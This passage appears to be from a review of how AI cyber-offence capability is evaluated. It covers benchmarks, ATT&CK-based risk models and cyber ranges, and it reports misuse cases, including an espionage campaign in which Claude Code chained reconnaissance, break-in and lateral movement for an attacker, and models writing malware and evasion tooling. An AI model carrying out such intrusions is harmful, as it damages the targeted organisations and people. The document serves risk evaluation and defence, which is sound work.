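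The second rate is more than twice as high, but one success more or less would change it by 20 percentage points. The number of puzzles under each label reflects what puzzle writers enjoy, which is unlikely to include searching through folders. Writing a challenge for each technique, as in 3CB, at least makes the gaps a deliberate choice.

Neither approach shows whether a model can use one technique to prepare for the next. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) measures that separately, on a practice network with 14 planted technique categories and 7 multi-stage attack chains. One score is the share of technique categories the system demonstrated, and another is the share of chain stages it completed.

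GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. Models without the paper's scaffolding managed simple, well-known attacks but failed at more complex ones, such as abusing the trust between separate parts of the network. The two scores are a clear improvement on a list of techniques, but GPT-6 Astra has already saturated the benchmark. The test also starts after the attacker has a working login, so the result is little evidence of how well a model can break into the network.

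### Understanding an attack and carrying it out

Some benchmarks use ATT&CK's tactics to test whether a model can follow an account of an attack. *AttackSeqBench* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 6,000 questions based on 408 reports on real attacks. A model might have to infer which tactic came between two others, or judge whether one action probably happened before another.

Without extra context, the best models correctly answered 59% of the questions about tactics, 71% of those about techniques and 69% of those about procedures. Three security experts, who answered a small sample, scored 51%, 71% and 64%. The models did at least as well as the experts, but the scores don't show that they could attack a network as well, because a model can correctly answer "Lateral Movement" without having to find a second machine or log in to it.

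The results also suggest that some models tended to answer yes whenever a procedure sounded plausible. GPT-4o was right on 95% of the procedure questions whose answer was yes, but on only 44% of those whose answer was no. A test on a cyber range would soon have revealed any step that didn't work.

The same distinction applies to defence. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives a model raw Windows logs from 106 attack procedures and asks it to find the exact times of the malicious events, with no hints. This is much closer to an analyst's job than answering questions about a report someone else has written.

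### Does a capable model mean a dangerous one?

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that even a realistic test of capability does not measure risk. An evaluator also needs a threat model that describes who would use the capability, against whom, how often and with what consequences.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 prompts based on ATT&CK techniques, each asking for help with one small job, such as fixing a script. The prompts did not state a malicious purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to 93% of them and answered 55% correctly, while GPT-4 responded to 99% and answered 52% correctly. When the prompts did state the malicious purpose, the two models complied with 64% and 68% of the requests.

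The prompts cover ATT&CK tactics unevenly. Defense Evasion has 23, while Resource Development, Initial Access and Lateral Movement have none. This was partly because the researchers needed answers they could check automatically, and partly because some requests make little sense outside a real attack, such as asking how to get into a network without specifying which one.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda nevertheless judged this kind of assistance to be only a moderate risk. The models helped people with some technical knowledge work a little faster, but did not let complete novices carry out whole attacks or let attackers reach many more victims.

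Their best example is phishing. Models could write convincing emails by 2023, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing reports that year. Another organisation's count of phishing attacks fell sharply when a provider of free web addresses closed, which suggests that attackers were limited more by the supply of addresses than by their ability to write emails. The number of attacks is an incomplete measure, however, because better emails could deceive more people even if attackers sent no more of them.

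Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so evaluators should test broadly and treat the results as an early warning. The past year supports this objection. The moderate rating was fair for a chatbot in early 2025, but it no longer fits agents like those Sperisen and colleagues tested in 2026.

Evidence about attackers' adoption of AI is also improving. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts real AI-enabled attacks by ATT&CK technique.

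### Nine scenarios and four factors

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try to convert capability scores into an amount of money. They model nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. One scenario, in which the attacker buys login details and steals data, closely resembles intrusion B, the invented break-in with a stolen password.

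For each scenario, they estimate the expected annual loss from four factors:

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

ATT&CK's tactics are the steps that determine the chance of success. Murray and colleagues considered attack trees instead but rejected them because a tree describes only one network, and there isn't enough data to fill in trees for all the networks an attacker might choose.

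The risk models include a tactic only if failing at it would clearly stop the attack. They sometimes give Reconnaissance a success rate of 100%, because an attacker who fails at it never launches the attack, and the number of attempts already reflects that. They sometimes leave out Defense Evasion because the success rates for the other tactics already account for the chance of getting caught.

The risk models divide a tactic into techniques mainly when each technique would need a different measure of AI ability. They leave a tactic whole if attackers nearly always succeed at it, or if the attackers' methods are too uncertain, as with a secretive state agency. This keeps each model much smaller than it would be if it listed hundreds of techniques.

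Techniques within a tactic can combine in three ways. The attacker may need all of them, may be able to try each one until something works, or may have to choose one. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting in through a software flaw and a 20% chance of getting in with a stolen password. If the attacker can try both and the chances are independent, the chance of entry is 44% (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2). If the attacker can try only one, the chance of entry is at most 30%.

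This improves on the Cyber Kill Chain's claim that one mitigation stops the attack. If the company fixes the flaw, the first attacker still has a 20% chance of entry, down from 44%.

### A ransomware attack on a small company

Murray and colleagues most closely examined a scenario in which a mid-level attacker exploits a flaw in a small company's public-facing software, steals the company's data and encrypts the originals. The attacker can then demand money both for unlocking the data and for not publishing it, which is called double extortion.

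The figures and choice of steps below are invented to show how such a model works. The example assumes that AI improves the attacker's chance of getting in and allows more attempts, but changes nothing else.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 25 | 40 |
| Initial Access | 30% | 45% |
| Execution | 80% | 80% |
| Privilege Escalation | 60% | 60% |
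| Lateral Movement | 70% | 70% |
| Exfiltration | 80% | 80% |
| Impact (encrypting the data) | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of success | 7.3% | 10.9% |
| Damage per success | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected annual loss | $14.5 million | $34.8 million |

The expected loss rises to 2.4 times its previous level (1.5 × 1.6). A capability test would measure only the improvement in Initial Access, because the number of attempts depends on how attackers use the time they save.

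The table also shows why some tactics matter more than others. Raising the success rate of Impact from 90% to 100% would increase the overall chance of success by about a ninth, whereas the improvement in Initial Access increases it by half. Murray and colleagues similarly did not ask experts about AI's effect on any step with a success rate of at least 85%.

### What the multiplication assumes

A model that multiplies the probabilities of the steps together requires the attacker to succeed at every tactic it includes, although ATT&CK does not require every attacker to use every tactic. In the example, an attacker who encrypts the data but fails to steal it counts as having failed, even though the company might still pay to get its files back. If Exfiltration were optional, the chance of success without AI would be 9.1% instead of 7.3%.

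Each step also either succeeds completely or fails, so the model can't represent an attacker stealing half the data. If the attacker uses a tactic several times, as often happens with Lateral Movement, a single probability covers all the uses together. Murray and colleagues accept these simplifications because a more detailed model would require far more estimates.

Multiplying the probabilities is exact, even when the steps depend on each other, if each probability is the chance of completing a step given that the attacker has completed all the earlier ones. Murray and colleagues simplify this by asking experts to consider only the previous step.

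They argue that this gives the same answer, because a failure at any tactic ends the attack. The answers are guaranteed to match only if an attacker must complete all the earlier steps before completing a later one. An evaluator can't assume this, because the order of steps in the model may differ from the order in the attack.

Suppose that half of all companies are badly defended and half are well defended. An attack has three steps, and the attacker succeeds at each one 90% of the time against a badly defended company and 10% against a well-defended one. Averaged over all companies, each step succeeds 50% of the time.

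| Method | Estimated chance of completing all three steps |
|---|---|
| Treat the steps as independent | 12.5% |
| Consider only the previous step | 33.6% |
| Consider all earlier steps | 36.5% |

The last figure is correct. Success at the first step suggests that the company is badly defended, so the later steps are more likely to succeed too. Taking only the previous step into account captures most of this effect, so the simplification causes little error here. Treating the steps as independent gives about a third of the correct figure. An evaluator who tests each tactic separately and multiplies the average scores would make this mistake.

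### Where the estimates come from

To connect these factors to benchmark scores, Murray and colleagues considered 24 benchmarks, including MITRE's TACTL. They chose Cybench, the collection of capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Neither groups its tasks by ATT&CK tactic.

Both benchmarks are more realistic than multiple-choice questions, but neither tests social engineering. Estimates of how much AI helps with phishing are therefore based on how well an AI model solves puzzles and finds flaws in code. Building the risk model on tactics makes it look better supported by tests than it is, because several steps have no test of their own.

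Nine security experts estimated the factors for the ransomware scenario. For each factor, they considered an AI system that could solve a given benchmark task and all the easier ones, then gave a best guess, a range and their confidence in the range. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert could have had 50 estimates to make. The experts then discussed their reasons and estimated everything again.

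Collecting estimates from human experts is too much work to repeat for every scenario, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the part of five experts. Its probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the AI's.

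The comparison is important because the other scenarios had no panel of human experts, although one expert did check the AI's figures for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, the models available in late 2025 increased the estimated risk. AI helped most with Execution, Impact and Initial Access. These results are suggestive at best, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

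The method lets evaluators enter a newer model's benchmark score without consulting the experts again, but they have to be careful about how they obtain that score. The risk model uses the hardest task that an AI system can solve in a single attempt, while a real attacker can devote more resources to a difficult target. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two cyber ranges and found that performance kept rising with the amount of computation, with no sign of levelling off. Once a model can solve every task in a benchmark, further improvements will not change the estimated risk.

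### From an estimate to a threshold

Murray and colleagues represent each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities affect which others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, also proposes Bayesian networks, but for deciding when the risk from a model has become unacceptable.

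Murray and colleagues divide an attack into tactics and follow the attacker from one to the next. The Berkeley paper's case study instead focuses on phishing, which ATT&CK spreads over several tactics. It considers how AI makes phishing messages more realistic, improves the selection and profiling of victims, automates infrastructure and increases the volume of attacks. It also discusses how defenders can use AI in response.

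The Berkeley approach is probably more useful for phishing, because a single probability for Initial Access would combine the quality of the message with the choice of victim, and a developer might want to restrict help with one more than the other. ATT&CK's tactics are better suited to a long intrusion, where the aim is to find which step limits the attacker.

The proposals also differ in how they would use new evidence. The Berkeley researchers want a network that evaluators can keep updating with test results, incident reports and other information. Murray and colleagues designed theirs to calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, and they warn that it cannot answer some other questions, such as how success at one tactic changes the odds at another. For example, an evaluator who learned that a new model was excellent at Discovery could not use their network to update the model's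 odds of success at Lateral Movement.

Most AI companies currently define thresholds by capability. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, includes automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Meta instead starts from outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. The Berkeley researchers object that many existing thresholds are only weakly based on evidence, and would prefer quantitative thresholds with explicit uncertainty.

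An expected annual loss could serve as such a threshold, but someone would have to decide how large a loss is acceptable and who should bear it. The estimate would also have to be much more precise than it is now. If human experts and an AI simulating experts can give estimates that differ tenfold for the same ransomware scenario, a developer could place a model above or below the threshold by choosing whose estimate to use.

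## What phase labels miss when AI runs a whole attack

Murray and colleagues' risk models assign each tactic a probability of success but do not show who decides which tactic to try next. When a person decides, the attack can go only as fast as they read results and type instructions, whereas an AI model may carry out the same tactics in a fraction of the time with very little human work. Anthropic can observe some of this directly because attackers use its Claude models.

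### What 832 banned accounts asked for

For *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account did and labelled the behaviour with version 18 of ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 of that version's tactics.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
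|---|---|
| Defense Evasion (any technique) | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Obscuring files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Impairing defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers mostly use AI to prepare, and much less to make decisions inside a live network. That fairly describes what these accounts asked Claude to do, but it may not describe the attacks. Someone who got malware from Claude could have moved through the victim's network with ordinary tools or another company's model, and Anthropic would not have seen it.

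The 832 accounts are not a random sample either, because Anthropic had to notice them first and the researchers then chose those with enough detail to label. An account that Anthropic banned after one vague question would probably not be included.

The study's largest category, Defense Evasion, was also out of date when the study appeared on 3 June 2026, because MITRE had split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment five weeks earlier. Obscuring code would now mostly fall under Stealth and impairing defences mostly under Defense Impairment, so each new tactic would probably cover more than half of the accounts.

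### A risk score out of 100

Anthropic gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which adds up three components.

| Component | Maximum points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | The attacker's intent, technical skill, efforts to avoid detection and any threat intelligence about them |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface is |
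| Impact | 30 | The actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

Claude grades the attacker's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. Automated classifiers and human investigators assess the impact. Tools that let a model act on its own, such as Claude Code, get more interface points than an ordinary chat.

The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had a mean score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues found no other technique that predicted the score nearly as well. The number of techniques an account used predicted the score poorly, with a correlation of only 0.27. A straight-line relationship with technique count would explain about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27 squared).

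Part of the lateral movement result comes from how the score is calculated. Guru and colleagues say lateral movement has one of the highest risk weights in their scoring, so accounts that used it were bound to score high. They checked for a similar problem with technical skill and found that removing it from the score barely changed the ranking. A better check for lateral movement would be to compare it with an outcome that Anthropic doesn't assign, such as the number of organisations that confirmed a break-in.

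The weak correlation between technique count and risk may partly reflect how accounts were selected for the study. If Anthropic investigates an account closely when it uses many techniques or tries something alarming, the accounts in the study with few techniques will mostly be alarming ones. Technique count would then look less closely related to risk than it is among all malicious accounts. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large this effect is.

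The same caution applies to the study's most worrying trend, the rise in the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. The score also depends partly on what the model can do, so the same request could have scored higher after Claude improved.

Changes in the techniques are better evidence, since they don't depend on the score. Between the two halves of the year, searching for accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more common and automated exfiltration 6.2% more common, while developing capabilities became 12% less common. The shifts are modest, but they all suggest that attackers were starting to use Claude later in an intrusion.

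ATT&CK's labels can still help in judging risk. In Anthropic's data, whether an account used lateral movement was more informative about risk than how many techniques it used. Evaluators testing AI models could likewise report each tactic separately instead of counting how many a model has covered.

### The campaign that scored 100

Guru and colleagues base their argument about orchestration mainly on one attacker, GTG-1002, whose espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attacker connected Claude Code to open-source security-testing tools and gave it strategic direction. Claude looked for exposed services, broke in, explored the internal networks, collected credentials and used them to reach other systems. It adapted when it encountered unexpected infrastructure. It also collected and compressed tens of thousands of records, though a person directed the final download.

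The campaign compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum score of 100. Its ATT&CK profile was much less remarkable. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, while the median account used 16 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had comparable profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because of the scaffolding it built around Claude Code, which let Claude link many stages of an attack without waiting for instructions. Using an agent did not distinguish it, since 80% of the accounts in the study misused Claude Code.

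Their account of the campaign makes this plausible, but the score of 100 is weak evidence for it because no component of the score measures orchestration directly. An attacker who broke into several governments would get a high impact score even if people had typed every command. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare attackers who had similar targets and techniques but left different shares of the decisions to AI, which the study doesn't do.

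The campaign works better as a counterexample, since it shows that an extremely serious attack can have an ordinary list of techniques. One case is enough to show this, much as Pols needed only a few cases to show that attackers don't have to complete every phase.

### Who chose the next step?

Intrusion A, the invented attack that began with a false invoice, shows what the list of techniques leaves out. Suppose two attackers carry it out in the same 13 steps. One asks a chatbot for help with each step and does the work by hand. The other gives an AI agent the company's name, then approves the final copying of the records. All the figures below are invented.

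| | Person runs the attack | AI agent runs the attack |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK tactics covered | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Steps completed | 13 | 13 |
| Steps that the AI chose | 0 | 12 |
| Human instructions | 40 | 2 |
| Time taken | 3 days | 2 hours |

ATT&CK and the two kill chains would give both attacks the same labels. But the second attacker could run dozens of intrusions in the time the first needs for one. In Murray and colleagues' formula, this speed would mostly affect the number of attempts, the factor that tests of separate tactics give the least information about.

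Guru and colleagues propose adding "cross-cutting categories" to ATT&CK for behaviour that links several techniques. Their examples include orchestrating a whole kill chain, choosing targets autonomously, deciding in real time where to go next, and carrying out an attack without human intervention. ATT&CK has no ID for any of these behaviours, although all 13,873 of their observations fitted an existing category. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how the framework could change.

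Such a category could apply to a whole series of steps, in addition to the tactic and technique for each one. This would help analysts find attacks like GTG-1002's, which a search by technique alone would mix with many lesser ones. It would also let companies report AI-run attacks in the same terms.

Victims usually cannot see who or what made a decision during an attack. A company's logs may show a login to the file server at 2.14 and a search of its folders at 2.15, but not whether a model, a script or a person typing quickly was responsible. Anthropic knows much more because it can read the prompts. ATT&CK depends heavily on public reports, many of them by investigators who see only the victim's side, and those investigators might rarely have enough evidence to use the new category.

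MITRE also has a reason to keep the tool separate from the behaviour. According to Positive Technologies, MITRE focuses on what attackers do because AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. That reasoning holds for many defensive decisions. A company that finds an intruder on its file server has to disconnect the machine whether the intruder is a person or an AI. However, a company that used to have three days to notice an intruder may now have two hours, and a category for AI orchestration could at least serve as a warning to expect that.

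The term "autonomous" would also need a careful definition. GTG-1002's operator set the direction and controlled the final extraction, so one analyst might call the campaign autonomous and another might call it supervised. Recording how many steps the AI chose, and which ones a person approved, would avoid a yes-or-no answer.

Evaluators can add the extra rows of the table to their own results without waiting for MITRE to settle these questions, because they have the full record of each test, including every human instruction.

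### What ATT&CK has added so far

MITRE had begun adding AI-run attacks to ATT&CK before Anthropic published its proposal. According to SCYTHE, a security company, version 19 of ATT&CK added an AI-orchestrated campaign in April 2026, along with a technique called Generate Content. A campaign in ATT&CK is an entry that describes a particular set of attacks and links to the techniques the attackers used.

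Version 20 followed in October. MITRE says this version added "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The Enterprise catalogue grew by five techniques and four sub-techniques, not all of which concern AI, but gained no new tactics.

This covers only part of Anthropic's proposal. More AI-related techniques make it easier to record what attackers use AI for, and a campaign entry can describe in words how the AI was involved. But MITRE's summary of the release mentions no category that spans tactics. An analyst looking for every attack in which AI chose the attack path would still have to read the campaign entries.

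Xcitium's *Claude AI and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a campaign in which one attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government bodies. The AI helped with reconnaissance, exploitation, intelligence gathering and exfiltration. Since the attacker used models from two companies, neither company's records would have covered the whole attack. A study like Anthropic's would have counted only the techniques that Claude helped with.

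The attacker also tried to reach the industrial control systems of a water utility in Monterrey. Dragos, an industrial security company, reports in *AI in the Breach* that Claude researched the equipment and made a large automated attempt to guess passwords, which failed. Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had got into those systems. A list of techniques would include the password guessing whether or not it worked, so a reader would need the description to learn that it failed.

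Claude also wrote the attacker a 17,000-line program for use after a break-in, with 49 modules based on publicly known techniques. A single program like this could add many techniques to an account's profile, including some the attacker never used against anyone. This is another reason not to treat the number of techniques as a measure of danger.

### Thirty-two steps to a network takeover

Evaluators can have a model attempt a whole attack instead of adding an orchestration label to separate tests, but they then have to decide what counts as progress. AISI wrote its own list of 32 steps for The Last Ones, from reconnaissance to a complete takeover of the simulated company's network. The model starts with access to the network, so its early exploration would probably count as Discovery in ATT&CK, not Reconnaissance.

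The attack's steps run in sequence, so the number a model completes shows how far it got along the planned route, in much more detail than the Cyber Kill Chain's phases would.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later results on the range. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the version AISI tested first, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. A finished attempt shows that the model could do each step when it needed to, use what it had learned earlier, and recover from its mistakes, which 32 separate tests could not show.

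The average number of steps is harder to interpret. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average, but three of its ten attempts reached all 32. The other seven must therefore have averaged about 18:

(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) ÷ 7 ≈ 18

Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished, averaged 16 steps. When the newer model failed, it got only a little further on average. Its lead came largely from the attempts that got past whatever stopped the others. An average of 18 doesn't show where the failed attempts stopped, since some could have ended at step 10 and others at step 25.

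Counting steps also weights them all equally, although some surely take much longer than others. If a human expert spent half the total time on the last ten steps, a model that completed the first 22 would have done 69% of the steps but only half the work.

A model can also fail a range for a reason that has little to do with what the range is meant to test. AISI's Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview could not finish it because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the industrial equipment. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Without a record of where the first version stopped, a reader could easily have mistaken this for a sudden gain in skill at attacking industrial systems.

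An attempt may also stop because it runs out of its token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) examined results from five models on The Last Ones, each with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Three were still making progress near the limit, so their last completed step partly reflects the budget AISI set. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early, while Claude Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

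McFadyen and colleagues also examined whether newer models do better because they solve new tasks, solve the same tasks more reliably, or need fewer tokens. They found all three kinds of improvement on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks. They left The Last Ones out of this analysis because it is a single long task. The steps of a whole attack depend on one another, which is part of what makes it realistic, but this also means that 32 steps provide much less independent evidence than 32 separate tasks.

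### A network with no planned route

AISI did not plant a route through Zero Energy, its hardest range, so the range has no list of steps. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

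| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. None of the three frameworks has a category for this, although it probably explains much of the models' success. AISI could see it only because the models had to find their own way in.

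Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence of reliability on this network. A model with a 78% chance of success per attempt would succeed all twelve times only about 5% of the time (0.78¹²). If a route had 20 required steps, a 78% chance overall would require nearly 99% at each step, counting any retries. An evaluator testing the steps separately would need a very large number of tests to establish that reliability for each one, and still wouldn't know whether the model could put the steps in order.

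Zero Energy is still only one network, so twelve attempts on it show less about other companies' networks than one attempt on each of twelve ranges would. The test conditions also favoured the models, so the result does not show how often a criminal using the public version would succeed.

Once models solve a range every time, the success rate no longer distinguishes between them. Both Astra models scored 100%, but GPT-6.2 Astra took little more than a third as long as the other and cost about 40% as much. Time and cost matter to an attacker deciding how many companies to target, but a table of completed phases would not include them.

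The result for GPT-5.6 Sol has the opposite problem, because failing every attempt could mean that the model never left its first machine or that it was one password short of taking over the network. The difference matters for predicting how the next model will do, since a small improvement might be enough to fix the second kind of failure.

Evaluators can still measure partial progress on such a range by recording which machines, accounts and network zones the model controls over time. A model that holds an ordinary account in the office zone has got less far than one that administers the servers, whichever route each took. Evaluators could then add ATT&CK tactics to show what the model was trying to do when it stopped. They should also note the zone, because an attacker may repeat the same tactics in each zone, as in Pols's loops.

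### Finding out why a model stopped

A record of what the model controls shows where it stopped but not why. Irregular designed CyScenarioBench to investigate why models stop. Irregular's staff study real incidents, identify the decisions and constraints the attackers faced, and turn those decisions and constraints into attack trees. They then build a new simulated organisation around each tree and keep it private so a model cannot have seen it before.

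These organisations have features that AISI's ranges lack. Irregular describes monitoring tools that react to the attacker, and simulated employees whose caution depends on their role. A model may have to keep a false story consistent over several conversations, or work out which systems a set of credentials gives access to. An evaluator could classify this work as Initial Access and Lateral Movement, but those labels would not show whether the model had kept track of what it knew.

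When a model fails, Irregular records the type of failure. The types include losing track of the context, choosing the wrong branch of the attack tree, following a plan to a dead end, troubleshooting badly, and assuming something impossible, such as having access it never gained. Each type would need a different improvement, even if all the failures happened during lateral movement.

Scores on single tasks can hide progress on whole attacks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that the model solved a scenario no earlier OpenAI model had solved. The model had little room to improve on separate network-attack challenges, where GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94%.

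Irregular's method depends on judgement, though. A model that keeps retrying a failed exploit when it already has a working password could be classified as troubleshooting badly or as following the wrong branch. Irregular says its measurements of how errors build up over a long attack are still coarse. Because the scenarios are private, outsiders can't check how it classified the failures.

The benchmark also doesn't yet fully cover several AI agents working together, and this omission is becoming more serious. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* mentions a recent case in which a group of autonomous agents sustained an intrusion for several days and crossed several security boundaries. If one agent explores while another collects passwords, a failure may come from how they share information, and neither agent's own record would necessarily show it.

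Even with a single agent, the reason an attack stops may lie outside the model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US contractor Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap piece of scaffolding then closed the gap between the models. The original ranking had measured how well each model could organise an attack without that scaffolding, which an attacker could easily add. To find out whether a model lacks a skill or only the means to organise its work, evaluators should repeat failed attempts with better scaffolding before they record the phase where it stopped.
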